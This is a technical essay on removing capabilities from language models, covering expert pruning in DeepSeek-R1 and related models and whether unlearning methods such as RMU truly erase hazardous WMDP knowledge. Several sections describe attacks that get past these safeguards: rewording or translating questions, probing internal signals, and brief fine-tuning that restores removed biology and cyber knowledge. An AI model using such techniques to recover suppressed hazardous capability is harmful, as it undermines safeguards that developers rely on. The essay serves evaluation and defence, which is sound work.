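A mixture-of-experts model looks easier to narrow than the model NVIDIA's team cut down, because most of it is already divided into separate experts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, nearly all of them in experts. If some experts handled only medicine and others only code, a developer could keep one group and delete the other. Newer models have overtaken R1, but it remains one of the largest models from which researchers have tried to remove experts.

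### How the router chooses experts

Most of R1's layers have 256 experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Let $h_t$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ when it reaches a layer. The router, a small set of weights trained along with the rest of the model, gives each expert a score for that token. It picks the eight with the highest scores and turns those scores into gate values $g_{i,t}$, which set how much each expert counts. All the other experts get a gate value of zero and do no work. Leaving out the shared expert, the layer then computes

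$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \sum_{i=1}^{256} g_{i,t}\,E_i(h_t)$$

where $E_i(h_t)$ is the output of expert $i$. The layer adds a weighted sum of eight outputs to the numbers it received.

The router and the experts learn together without assigned subjects, so any specialisation is a by-product of training. The router also selects experts separately for each token, so the words of a single question about a drug dose may go to many different experts.

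When an expert is deleted, the router uses the next expert in its ranking instead. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) analyses the error this causes, which is small if the deleted expert had a low gate value or if its replacement produces a similar output. That helps a company shrink a model, but it is a problem if the company wants to remove an ability.

### Scoring experts with 25 problems

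The main study of removing experts from R1 is *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, by Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025). Their method, EASY-EP, starts with 25 sample problems from the target domain. The full model answers them, then the team runs the problems and answers back through it and records what each expert does. A small sample is enough because R1 uses much the same experts throughout a domain. With five programming problems, the method identified over 90 per cent of the 128 experts per layer that mattered most for programming, and with 25 it identified 99 per cent.

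Older methods ranked experts by how often the router picked them or by their gate values. EASY-EP also considers the size of an expert's output and how much the layer changed the token. An expert's score is

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert E_i(h_t)\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t)\bigr)$$

The gate value times the size of the expert's output is the size of what the expert adds to the token. The last factor weights each token by how much the layer changes the direction of the token's vector. The NVIDIA team used the same kind of measure to choose which layers to delete.

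Suppose two experts work on the same token, and the cosine is 0.7, so the token's weight is 0.3.

| | Gate value | Output size | Gate × size | Times token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Expert B | 0.10 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Ranking by gate values would put A far ahead, but B changes the token more and gets the higher score. If the cosine were 0.99, both experts' scores from this token would be only a thirtieth as large. Dong and colleagues found experts like B in R1, with modest gate values and unusually large outputs.

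These corrections matter a lot when many experts are removed. With a quarter of its experts kept, R1 solved 72.8 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, when the experts were ranked by the full score, but only 2.7 per cent when they were ranked by gate values alone.

### Half the experts are enough

The team kept either 128 or 64 experts in each layer, without retraining. They made a separate model for each of six domains and tested each model in its own domain. They also made one model for all six by adding up each expert's share of the total score in each domain. The table gives scores in per cent. The average covers eight tests, including two more maths competitions.

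| Test | Full R1 | Half kept | Quarter kept | Random half | Half kept, one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 77.1 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 8.3 | 75.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 57.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 70.9 | 70.1 | 67.5 | 35.0 | 70.4 |
| Medical exam (USMLE) | 92.7 | 91.7 | 26.6 | 57.7 | 91.2 |
| Finance exam (FinanceIQ) | 82.1 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
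| Computer tasks (AgentBench-OS) | 40.5 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 7.6 | 34.2 |
| Average of eight tests | 67.2 | 66.6 | 45.2 | 17.4 | 61.5 |

With half of its experts removed, R1 did almost as well as before in whichever domain the team had chosen. The choice of experts clearly mattered, since removing a random half left an average score of only 17.4 per cent. By contrast, the MIT team found that random pruning of an ordinary Llama model did about as well as targeted pruning, but they retrained that model at length afterwards, while R1 had no retraining.

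With only a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 still did well in maths and science, but its medical exam score fell from 92.7 to 26.6 per cent. The team also pruned DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same design but doesn't reason at length before answering. With a quarter of its experts, that model scored 84.6 per cent on the medical exam, against 87.5 with all of them. This suggests that R1's score didn't fall simply because medical knowledge needs more experts than maths does.

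Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning leaves R1's subject knowledge mostly intact but damages its ability to produce long answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the maths version still solved problems that need very long answers. But some of the pruned models certainly failed for reasons other than missing knowledge. A version of R1 that kept a random quarter of its experts scored zero on the multiple-choice medical exam, which is worse than guessing.

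The sample problems also have to resemble the work. When the team used ordinary web pages to choose which half of the experts to keep, R1 solved no AIME problems. With text from the maths part of a pretraining collection, it solved only 29.3 per cent. The experts that R1 uses to read about maths apparently differ somewhat from those it uses to solve problems. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), however, reports that public text resembling the pretraining data can be a good substitute for task data, and that samples in another language can also work. The results may differ because R1 writes out long reasoning, which web pages rarely resemble.

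### Deleting the experts for one subject

Dong and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which is closer to what someone worried about a dangerous subject would want. They ranked the experts in each layer of R1 by gate value for maths, programming and science, then deleted those in the top 128 for only one subject.

| Experts deleted | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
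| Peculiar to maths | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Peculiar to programming | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Peculiar to science | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Each deletion lowered the score in its own subject by 7 to 12 points and in any other subject by at most about 2, and several scores rose slightly. So R1 has experts that matter mainly for one subject. But R1 could still do maths without its maths experts and science without its science experts. Without the maths experts, it solved 87 per cent as many competition problems as before. Without the science experts, it kept about three-quarters of its original score on a science test with four options per question, after a correction for guessing.

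When the team repeated the experiment with EASY-EP scores instead of gate values, the loss was about 4 points in maths, 1 in programming and 13 in science. EASY-EP is the better measure of importance, and its lists for different subjects overlap more, so there were fewer experts specific to one subject to delete.

The team kept all the experts that several subjects use, as well as those that ranked highly for none of the three, and the router could fall back on both. Small deletions often make little difference for the same reason. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds new experts to a model in order to remove them later. As a control, the researchers deleted eight original experts at random from each layer of another large model. The model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell only from 79.4 to 78.9 per cent.

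The single model pruned for all six domains kept over 90 per cent of R1's average score with half the experts, although its finance score fell by 24 points. This also suggests that much of the model's ability in maths, medicine and programming lies in experts that those domains share. A developer can't delete those experts to remove medical ability without damaging the other abilities.

### What the pruned models could still do

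Dong and colleagues tested the half-size maths, programming and science models on subjects outside their domains, which many studies of pruning don't do.

| Model | Maths | Programming | Science | Medical exam | Finance exam | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Pruned for maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Pruned for programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
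| Pruned for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

The models became narrower. The maths model scored half as high as R1 on the medical exam, lower than a model that kept a random half of R1's experts. Yet it kept nearly three-quarters of R1's programming score, and the programming model still solved about half as many competition maths problems as R1. The science model stayed strong in medicine, which is unsurprising because the subjects are related. Dong and colleagues think that pruning for one domain also preserves a core of experts for general reasoning.

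A hospital that bought the science model would therefore have a system that writes programs nearly as well as R1. The model falls well short of even the weakest definition of bounded, which requires only that it not write code in ordinary use.

The losses could also be easier to reverse than the table suggests. The half-size models still have roughly 340 billion weights, which is plenty of room to relearn a subject. The team left training after pruning to future work, so nobody knows how quickly it would restore the lost scores. R1's full weights are also public, so anyone who wants the deleted experts can use the original model. A supplier with a private base model wouldn't have this problem.

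Expert pruning is a very attractive way to save memory. R1 must keep every expert in memory because the router may choose any of them for the next token, even though each token uses only eight. The full model takes about 750 gigabytes in its compact format, and the team ran it on two machines with eight processors each. The half-size version fits on one machine and produced about three times as much text for the same hardware. Pruning hardly changes the amount of arithmetic per token, since each token still uses eight experts. Lasby and colleagues also present their own method as a way to save memory, and report that two other very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, lost at most 2 per cent on programming tests with half their experts removed.

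Researchers who prune experts to save memory have little reason to measure what the model can no longer do. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), for example, tests its method only on maths and programming, the same abilities it uses to choose which experts to remove.

Developers can also mistake a change in the router for the removal of knowledge. *GRIP* (2026) points out that unlearning can retrain the router to send questions away from the experts that hold the answers. The model then fails a test of that knowledge even though the knowledge is still in its weights.

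### A translator that failed on every input

An attempt to make a small translation model shows how misleading failure can be. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) started from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts in each layer. They kept the experts that received the largest share of the gate values during translation, and kept more experts in layers that processed languages differently.

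Removing half the experts without retraining lowered translation quality only from 0.942 to 0.930, scored automatically on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had chosen which experts to keep using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but the pruned models also translated Russian, Spanish and Mandarin well. That is useful to a translation company, but it also means that choosing experts for four languages did not confine the model to those languages.

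With 87.5 per cent of the experts removed, the model failed on every input, producing malformed text or reasoning in endless loops. The team then fine-tuned it on 10,000 translations written by the original model, and translation quality rose to 0.871. Ten thousand examples are very few for teaching a model to translate between English and five other languages, so most of the skill must have survived in the remaining experts and the layers that all tokens share. Martin and colleagues conclude that pruning often disrupts how a model carries out a task more than its underlying ability.

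The team wanted the restored ability and had kept experts chosen to support it. An ability that a developer had tried to remove might return more slowly. The team tested only translation, so the study doesn't show whether the small model also lost its maths or chemistry.

### Experts with assigned subjects

R1's developers let specialisation emerge by itself. An older design assigned subjects to experts before training. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including medical papers, US court opinions, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Each layer had one expert per kind. During training, every token of a court opinion went only to the legal expert, so the gate value was 1 for that expert and 0 for the rest.

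To remove a subject, the team switched off its expert and ran the model with the other seven. They compared the result with a model they had trained from scratch with old books in place of that subject's data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher figure means worse prediction.

| Text | All experts | Subject's expert removed | Never trained on the subject |
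|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off the expert lowered the model's performance more than four-fifths of the way to that of a model never trained on the subject. On news and general web text, the model did worse than one never trained on them. On medicine, performance fell only about two-thirds of the way.

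This is a much better result than deleting R1's maths experts gave, and it is right to compare the reduced model with one that never had the subject. No such comparison exists for R1. But these models were tiny, with about half a billion weights in all, and predicting the next token of a medical paper is very different from answering a medical question. The attention layers and token embeddings also learned from every subject, so Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten everything about that expert's subject. They did not retrain the reduced models to see how fast a subject would return.

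A drawback of the design is that a developer has to sort the training text by subject in advance, and real text doesn't divide neatly into subjects. The team's models did better when they mixed several experts, even on text from the subjects they had trained on. Reddit users discuss medicine and law, so the Reddit expert would retain some knowledge of both after the medical and legal experts were removed.

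### Specialised neurons inside shared experts

Experts may be the wrong unit to delete from models like R1, because each expert is itself a small network with hundreds or thousands of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) measured each neuron's contribution to a layer's output as the product of the neuron's activity, its expert's gate value and the size of its outgoing weights. For each domain, the paper then selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most.

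In six models, the sets of neurons selected using two samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent. Sets selected using samples from different domains overlapped by 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. So the models contain neurons that specialise in maths, medicine or code. These neurons are concentrated in some experts, but not separated into experts of their own. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons, and together they contained 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons selected only for that domain.

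Zhou and colleagues use this finding to settle a dispute about whether experts specialise by subject. An expert can serve several domains and still receive more tokens from the one whose neurons it mostly holds. The finding also fits what happened when Dong and colleagues deleted R1's peculiar experts, though Zhou and colleagues did not include R1 in the six models they studied. Deleting the experts richest in medical neurons would leave between a sixth and a third of the purely medical neurons, and all the neurons that medicine shares with other subjects. It would also remove some neurons for other subjects.

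Removing individual neurons might therefore be more precise, but so far researchers have mostly used it for compression. With a quarter of the neurons in their experts removed, the six models kept between 91 and 98 per cent of their performance across several domains. At that level, removing neurons worked better than removing whole experts in one model, but it worked worse in another when half were removed. These results don't show how cleanly a developer could remove a single subject.

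Test format also affected which neurons were selected. Within the same subject, the neurons selected with multiple-choice questions and those selected with writing tasks overlapped by only 35 per cent on average, far less than those selected with two samples in the same format. A developer who removed the neurons selected with multiple-choice biology questions, and then tested the model with a multiple-choice biology exam, could easily miss what the model can still write about biology.

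### Parts whose loss damages everything

Deleting certain neurons or experts ruins the model, which can look like a very successful removal of one capability. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ranked 1.35 million neurons in the experts of a small Qwen model by their importance for school maths, and switched off the top 12. The maths score fell from 35.9 to 0.8 per cent, while the average on three multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7.

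The 12 neurons are not specific to maths. Removing them also cut the programming average from 28.6 to 10.7 and garbled many of the model's answers. He and colleagues trace the damage to the model's attention sink. Language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it contains, and this keeps their output stable as they write. Without the 12 neurons, attention to the first token fell by about 70 per cent in the middle layers. A model in that state can still pick an answer from a list, because that takes only one token, but it can't write out the many steps of a calculation, which is why its maths suffered.

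Whole experts can play the same role. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few experts in each model they studied produce far larger outputs than the rest, and that these outputs create the attention sink. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these super experts among its 6,144 experts, and R1 has ten. The super experts were the same whether the text was an encyclopaedia, a Chinese exam, maths or code, and later training of the base model did not change them in the models the team checked.

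When Su and colleagues deleted R1's ten super experts, its average on five maths, science and programming tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8 per cent. Deleting experts at random left the average at 75.5 per cent. Any narrowed version of R1 therefore has to keep all ten, whatever its subject. EASY-EP probably keeps them automatically, because it ranks experts with large outputs higher, but a ranking by how often the router picks each expert could discard them.

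Without its ten super experts, R1 scored 5 per cent on the four-choice science test, where guessing would give 25. It still predicted ordinary encyclopaedia text fairly well, with perplexity rising from 3.3 to 5.2. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would have a much higher perplexity. R1 needed the ten experts to give an answer, but much of the knowledge behind its answers was probably still in the other experts.

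## Testing whether a removed capability is gone

Without ten of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than random guessing on a science test, although much of its knowledge was probably intact. Researchers have studied such misleading scores most closely in unlearned models, whose developers often cited near-chance scores as evidence that knowledge of a subject was gone.

Many of these studies use an exam and a method that Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. The exam is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. The method is RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning. Like circuit breakers, it acts on the model's internal signals. Write $h(x)$ for the signals that text $x$ produces at one layer, and $h_0(x)$ for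 the same signals in the original model. RMU trains the model to minimise

$$\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The first term replaces the signals for the unwanted subject with noise, and the second keeps everything else where it was.

RMU appears very effective on WMDP, the benchmark it was introduced with. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. It scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, against 64.4 for the original, and lost only one point on MMLU. After the usual correction for guessing, the biology scores are about 7 per cent and 53 per cent.

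### Asking in other forms

The easiest further test is to change how the questions are asked. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reworded the questions, translated them, and put five solved questions from another subject before them. One unlearned Llama 3 model's score on WMDP biology rose from 3.0 to 37.4 per cent when the questions were in Hindi.

That jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the low English score mostly reflected how rarely the model answered. Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong, and in English the model answered only about one question in twenty, getting 59 per cent of those right. The RMU version of the same model rose from 10.8 to only 21.3 per cent, which is still below what guessing would score.

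Adversarial prompts can reveal differences between unlearning methods that score about the same on a standard test. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared RMU with simNPO, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable. On Llama 3 8B, RMU lowered the biology score from 69.1 per cent to 25.0 per cent, and simNPO lowered it to 26.1 per cent. When the team tried several kinds of adversarial prompt and took the best result, the RMU model scored 28.1 per cent and the simNPO model scored 60.1 per cent.

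RMU resisted the prompts, but it also badly damaged the model's other abilities. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 harmless expert questions closely related to the removed subject. The original model answered all of them correctly, while the RMU model answered only 26. RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60 to 40. The model may resist the prompts because it has become bad at biology questions in general.

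If a model answers a reworded question correctly, it still has the knowledge, provided the prompt didn't give away the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack because its prompts leaked clues. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU had resisted many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts. Even so, rewording questions is the one test a customer can run without the weights, and it bears directly on the claim that no prompt will elicit the ability from the model as delivered.

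### Probing the internal signals

Probing skips the model's answer. Researchers run questions through the model, record its internal signals $h$ at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict a property of interest, such as whether a statement is true. The usual probe is linear:

$$p=\operatorname{sigmoid}(w^\top h+b)$$

Only $w$ and $b$ are trained, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that probes should be this simple so that they detect what a state already encodes instead of learning the task themselves.

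A probe can detect knowledge that never reaches a model's output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why this can happen in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. A language model's last step multiplies its internal activations by a matrix to give every token a score. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, the token probabilities stay the same, so anything the model encodes along that direction doesn't affect its answers.

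They also found this in practice when they trained a more powerful probe, a decoder that writes out whole answers, on part of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest. Asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party, an unlearned model answered 2004, while the decoder, reading a layer slightly below the output, gave the correct answer, 2005.

But *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that information can be present in a model without the model using it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that anyone could easily get the model to act on that information.

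A failed probe is more likely to mislead. Łucki and colleagues read the RMU model's preferred answer at every layer by passing its activations through its own output step, which serves the same purpose as a trained probe. The best layer scored 31.8 per cent, so the knowledge seemed to be gone from the activations too. A very short round of fine-tuning then brought almost all of it back. Activations hold only what the model computes for a particular question, so if RMU's noise stops the model from looking up a fact, the fact never appears there, even though the weights still store it.

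### Retraining on a fixed budget

Relearning tests check whether a removed capability remains in the weights by retraining the model for a fixed amount of training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, trains every model on the same 50 documents from the forgotten subject, for five passes and at most 500 training steps. The amount of training is kept small so that the result reflects how easily the ability comes back.

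Two controls help to tell whether the retraining uncovered old knowledge or taught the subject afresh.

One control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses this comparison to define unlearning: an unlearned model should do no better on a concept than a model that never trained on any instance of it. The control is easy to arrange for invented facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made up names and birth years and gave the retraining to a model that had never seen them. That model's best score was 31.2 per cent, so the retraining taught it very little. For a real subject such as virology, the control is expensive because it requires training a whole comparison model without that subject.

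The other control is to test the model on facts that were not in the relearning data. Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They had the model unlearn all of these facts, then retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the rest (157 questions). The retraining doesn't reveal the answers to the test questions, so if the model scores far above chance, those answers were probably still in the weights after unlearning.

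### Calculating the recovered share

With a never-trained control, the recovered share is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{relearned}}-S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{control}}}$$

where $S_{\text{control}}$ is the never-trained model's score after the same training. $R$ is 0 if the narrowed model relearns no better than a model that never had the ability, and 1 if the ability returns in full. The scores below are invented for illustration.

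| Model | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Narrowed | 30 |
| Narrowed, after relearning | 70 |
| Never-trained control, after the same training | 40 |

Without the control, a tester would say that the model had regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, or 80 per cent. But the training alone takes a model with no prior knowledge to 40, so

$$R=\frac{70-40}{80-40}=75\%$$

The correction is small here because the control learned little. If the control had reached 65, $R$ would be only 5/15, or 33 per cent, for the same narrowed model.

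Deeb and Roger report a simpler ratio, the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. With the numbers above, this would be 70/80, or 87.5 per cent, if the original model still scored 80 after retraining. Because the scores include correct guesses, a model with none of the tested knowledge that scored 25 by guessing would have a recovery rate of 31 per cent. Their figures therefore do not measure the share of lost knowledge that was recovered.

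### What the 2024 tests found

Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. Retraining still brought back much of the unlearned material even when they strengthened RMU until the model's score on the material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25 per cent.

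The results differed for the invented birth years, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. They suspect that facts added this way are less deeply embedded in the model and easier to remove. This is a serious problem for the field, because a popular benchmark, TOFU, consists of facts about fictitious authors that researchers first add to a model by fine-tuning. A method that looks durable on TOFU can still fail on what a model learned in its original training.

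Łucki and colleagues used less training and no material on the forgotten subject. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on ten examples from the material the models were supposed to retain. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. NPO is an older relative of simNPO, and the last row shows a model that the team simply trained to refuse.

| Model | Asked directly | Best internal readout | After ten unrelated examples |
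|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 66.2 | – |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 48.2 | 57.0 |

Ten examples chosen to exclude hazardous biology can't teach it to a model. Of the three methods, RMU was the best at hiding knowledge from the internal readout but the easiest to reverse. By this measure, it gave less protection than ordinary refusal training.

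Doshi and Stickland got the same result with general web text. Retraining raised the RMU version of Zephyr from 14.6 to 65.7 per cent on WMDP biology, while the original scored 66.3. This took about 20 minutes on one processor, and in most of their experiments on a broader set of biology articles, a tenth of that retraining was enough. They conclude that these methods teach a model a filter and leave the information in place. A customer could therefore undo the unlearning by accident while fine-tuning the model for ordinary work, much as a bank could restore general knowledge to NVIDIA's half-size classifier by retraining it on headlines.

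### Newer methods

Unlearning has become more precise since 2024, but not reliably more durable. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how changes to the weights would affect the model's other behaviour, then chooses changes that suppress the unwanted text while affecting that behaviour as little as possible. On Zephyr, the method matched RMU's biology score (30.1 against 30.4 per cent) and altered the model's replies to ordinary instructions about 40 per cent less than RMU did.

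They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, and nearly all the biology performance came back. None of the methods they tested withstood the fine-tuning. Their own method held up best when the training text was Wikipedia articles, but it failed when the text was related biology papers, including harmless ones. McKinney and colleagues say the method doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

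It may still be useful to a company that keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model. The company can store the change that unlearning made and add it again afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

This lowered the biology score again, even in models that the team had retrained on the forgotten material itself.

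A method from May 2026 does much better under retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at how unlearning changes a model's internal signals. Those signals vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and retraining mostly changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is about

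$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the signals vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction varies 100 times as much as another. By the time retraining has undone 90 per cent of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2 per cent along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the signals before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the rest. They tested this method, minor component unlearning (MCU), on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's held-out design. MLP breaking, one of their starting points, is similar to circuit breakers. CIR is an earlier technique that removes common directions from each training update. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the held-out WMDP questions and the percentage of the lost points that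 retraining restored. There was no never-trained control.

| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Retrained | Share restored | Biology: unlearned | Retrained | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 18 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 9 |

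The original model scored 57.6 per cent on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0 per cent on biology. The best combination kept both scores fairly close to guessing after retraining, and its MMLU score was within a point of the original's. This is a large improvement on RMU, but most of it comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU only lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent.

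In *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues changed how training updates the weights. Standard training adjusts each number in a weight matrix more or less separately, while their method adjusts the whole matrix together. On WMDP the gains for RMU were small, with the biology score falling from 30.8 to 30.3 per cent and MMLU rising from 53.9 to 54.8. For their relearning test, they made a model forget a tenth of the TOFU data and then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten portion. With each of three unlearning objectives, a short prompt could draw less text out of models trained with the new updates, and with NPO the model stayed close to one that had never seen the forgotten authors.

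Choi and colleagues were right to include that comparison model, which many studies leave out. But the facts had been added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts much easier to remove permanently, so I expect the method to work less well on WMDP.

Another approach is to train the model against a probe, so that the probe can no longer read the unwanted knowledge from the model's internal signals. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, did this for toxic language and report strong resistance to relearning, though only in models of up to about two billion weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues did it for news articles. After retraining, their model scored 19 per cent lower on knowledge of the articles than a model treated with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, a fairly modest gain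 for a method that directly targets hidden knowledge.

### How far a result reaches

A relearning result holds only for the amount of retraining the tester tried. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claims only to rank them. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a new method resisted relearning better than RMU and NPO at every length of training. But after ten passes over data that included the forgotten facts, all three had recovered a great deal, scoring 0.752 for the new method, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that rise is probably new learning, because the models had trained on the facts themselves so many times.

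A weak test can also make every removal method look durable. With one common training algorithm, *Distance Is Not Enough* recovered nothing from any model, and it rightly treats that setting as uninformative. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult, and after a wide search over training settings, they matched the accuracy they got from fine-tuning the original model. A developer who reports that relearning failed should therefore say how many settings the testers tried and show that the same attack works on a model known to retain a hidden capability.

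The held-out design can miss remaining knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The design also needs facts that are independent of each other, which rules out most skills. For example, training on some programming problems makes a model better at others, so the problems can't be cleanly split into retraining and held-out sets, and the test has to rely entirely on the never-trained control.

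### Testing for everything else

WMDP covers only a few subjects, while a model narrowed to a single task is supposed to have lost all its other capabilities. Researchers have no agreed way to sample such a wide range of capabilities, but they could adapt parts of these studies.

Deeb and Roger came closest. They sorted MMLU's subjects into ten groups with little information in common and made a model forget five of them. They then retrained it on four of the five and tested it on the fifth, and accuracy there returned almost to its original level. Researchers could run the same test on NVIDIA's 5-billion-weight headline classifier by retraining it on some subjects, testing it on others, and comparing it with a network of the same size that learned only from headlines. Higher accuracy than that network on the held-out subjects would show that the classifier still held general knowledge, while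 a result no better than the network's would be evidence of removal that at least covered subjects left out of the retraining.

McKinney and colleagues compared each unlearned model with the original on 30,000 varied instructions and read the replies that had changed most. They found that one method had badly damaged the model's ability to program, although its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.4 to 56.7 per cent. For a model narrowed to one job, a tester could instead look for requests unrelated to that job on which the model still behaves like the original.

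Random sampling can put an upper limit on the share of a task pool that a narrowed model can still do. If the model fails 300 out of 300 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it can do no more than about 1 per cent of the pool. However, that 1 per cent might include the task that matters most, and nobody has a pool that covers everything a foundation model can do.

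## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

Relearning tests repeatedly show that unlearned models retain the supposedly removed knowledge in their weights. A developer could discard those weights and train a new network only on the unlearned model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* and found that it works well in small models. They first examined how much a model's behaviour reveals about what it could relearn.

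### A near-perfect imitation that relearned quickly

The team trained its own small models so that it could control their training data. For the language setting, it trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The aim was to remove the Korean and keep the English. For the arithmetic setting, it trained a model with 300 million weights on equations and word problems covering all four operations. The aim was to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction. For each setting, the team also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design whose training data never included the unwanted material.

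An oracle, which has never learned Korean, behaves exactly as an unlearned model should. The team therefore trained the full model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. By the end, the gap between the two was close to zero. The team gave the same training to a second network with random starting weights. All three models then behaved almost identically, although only the one that started as the full model had ever learned Korean.

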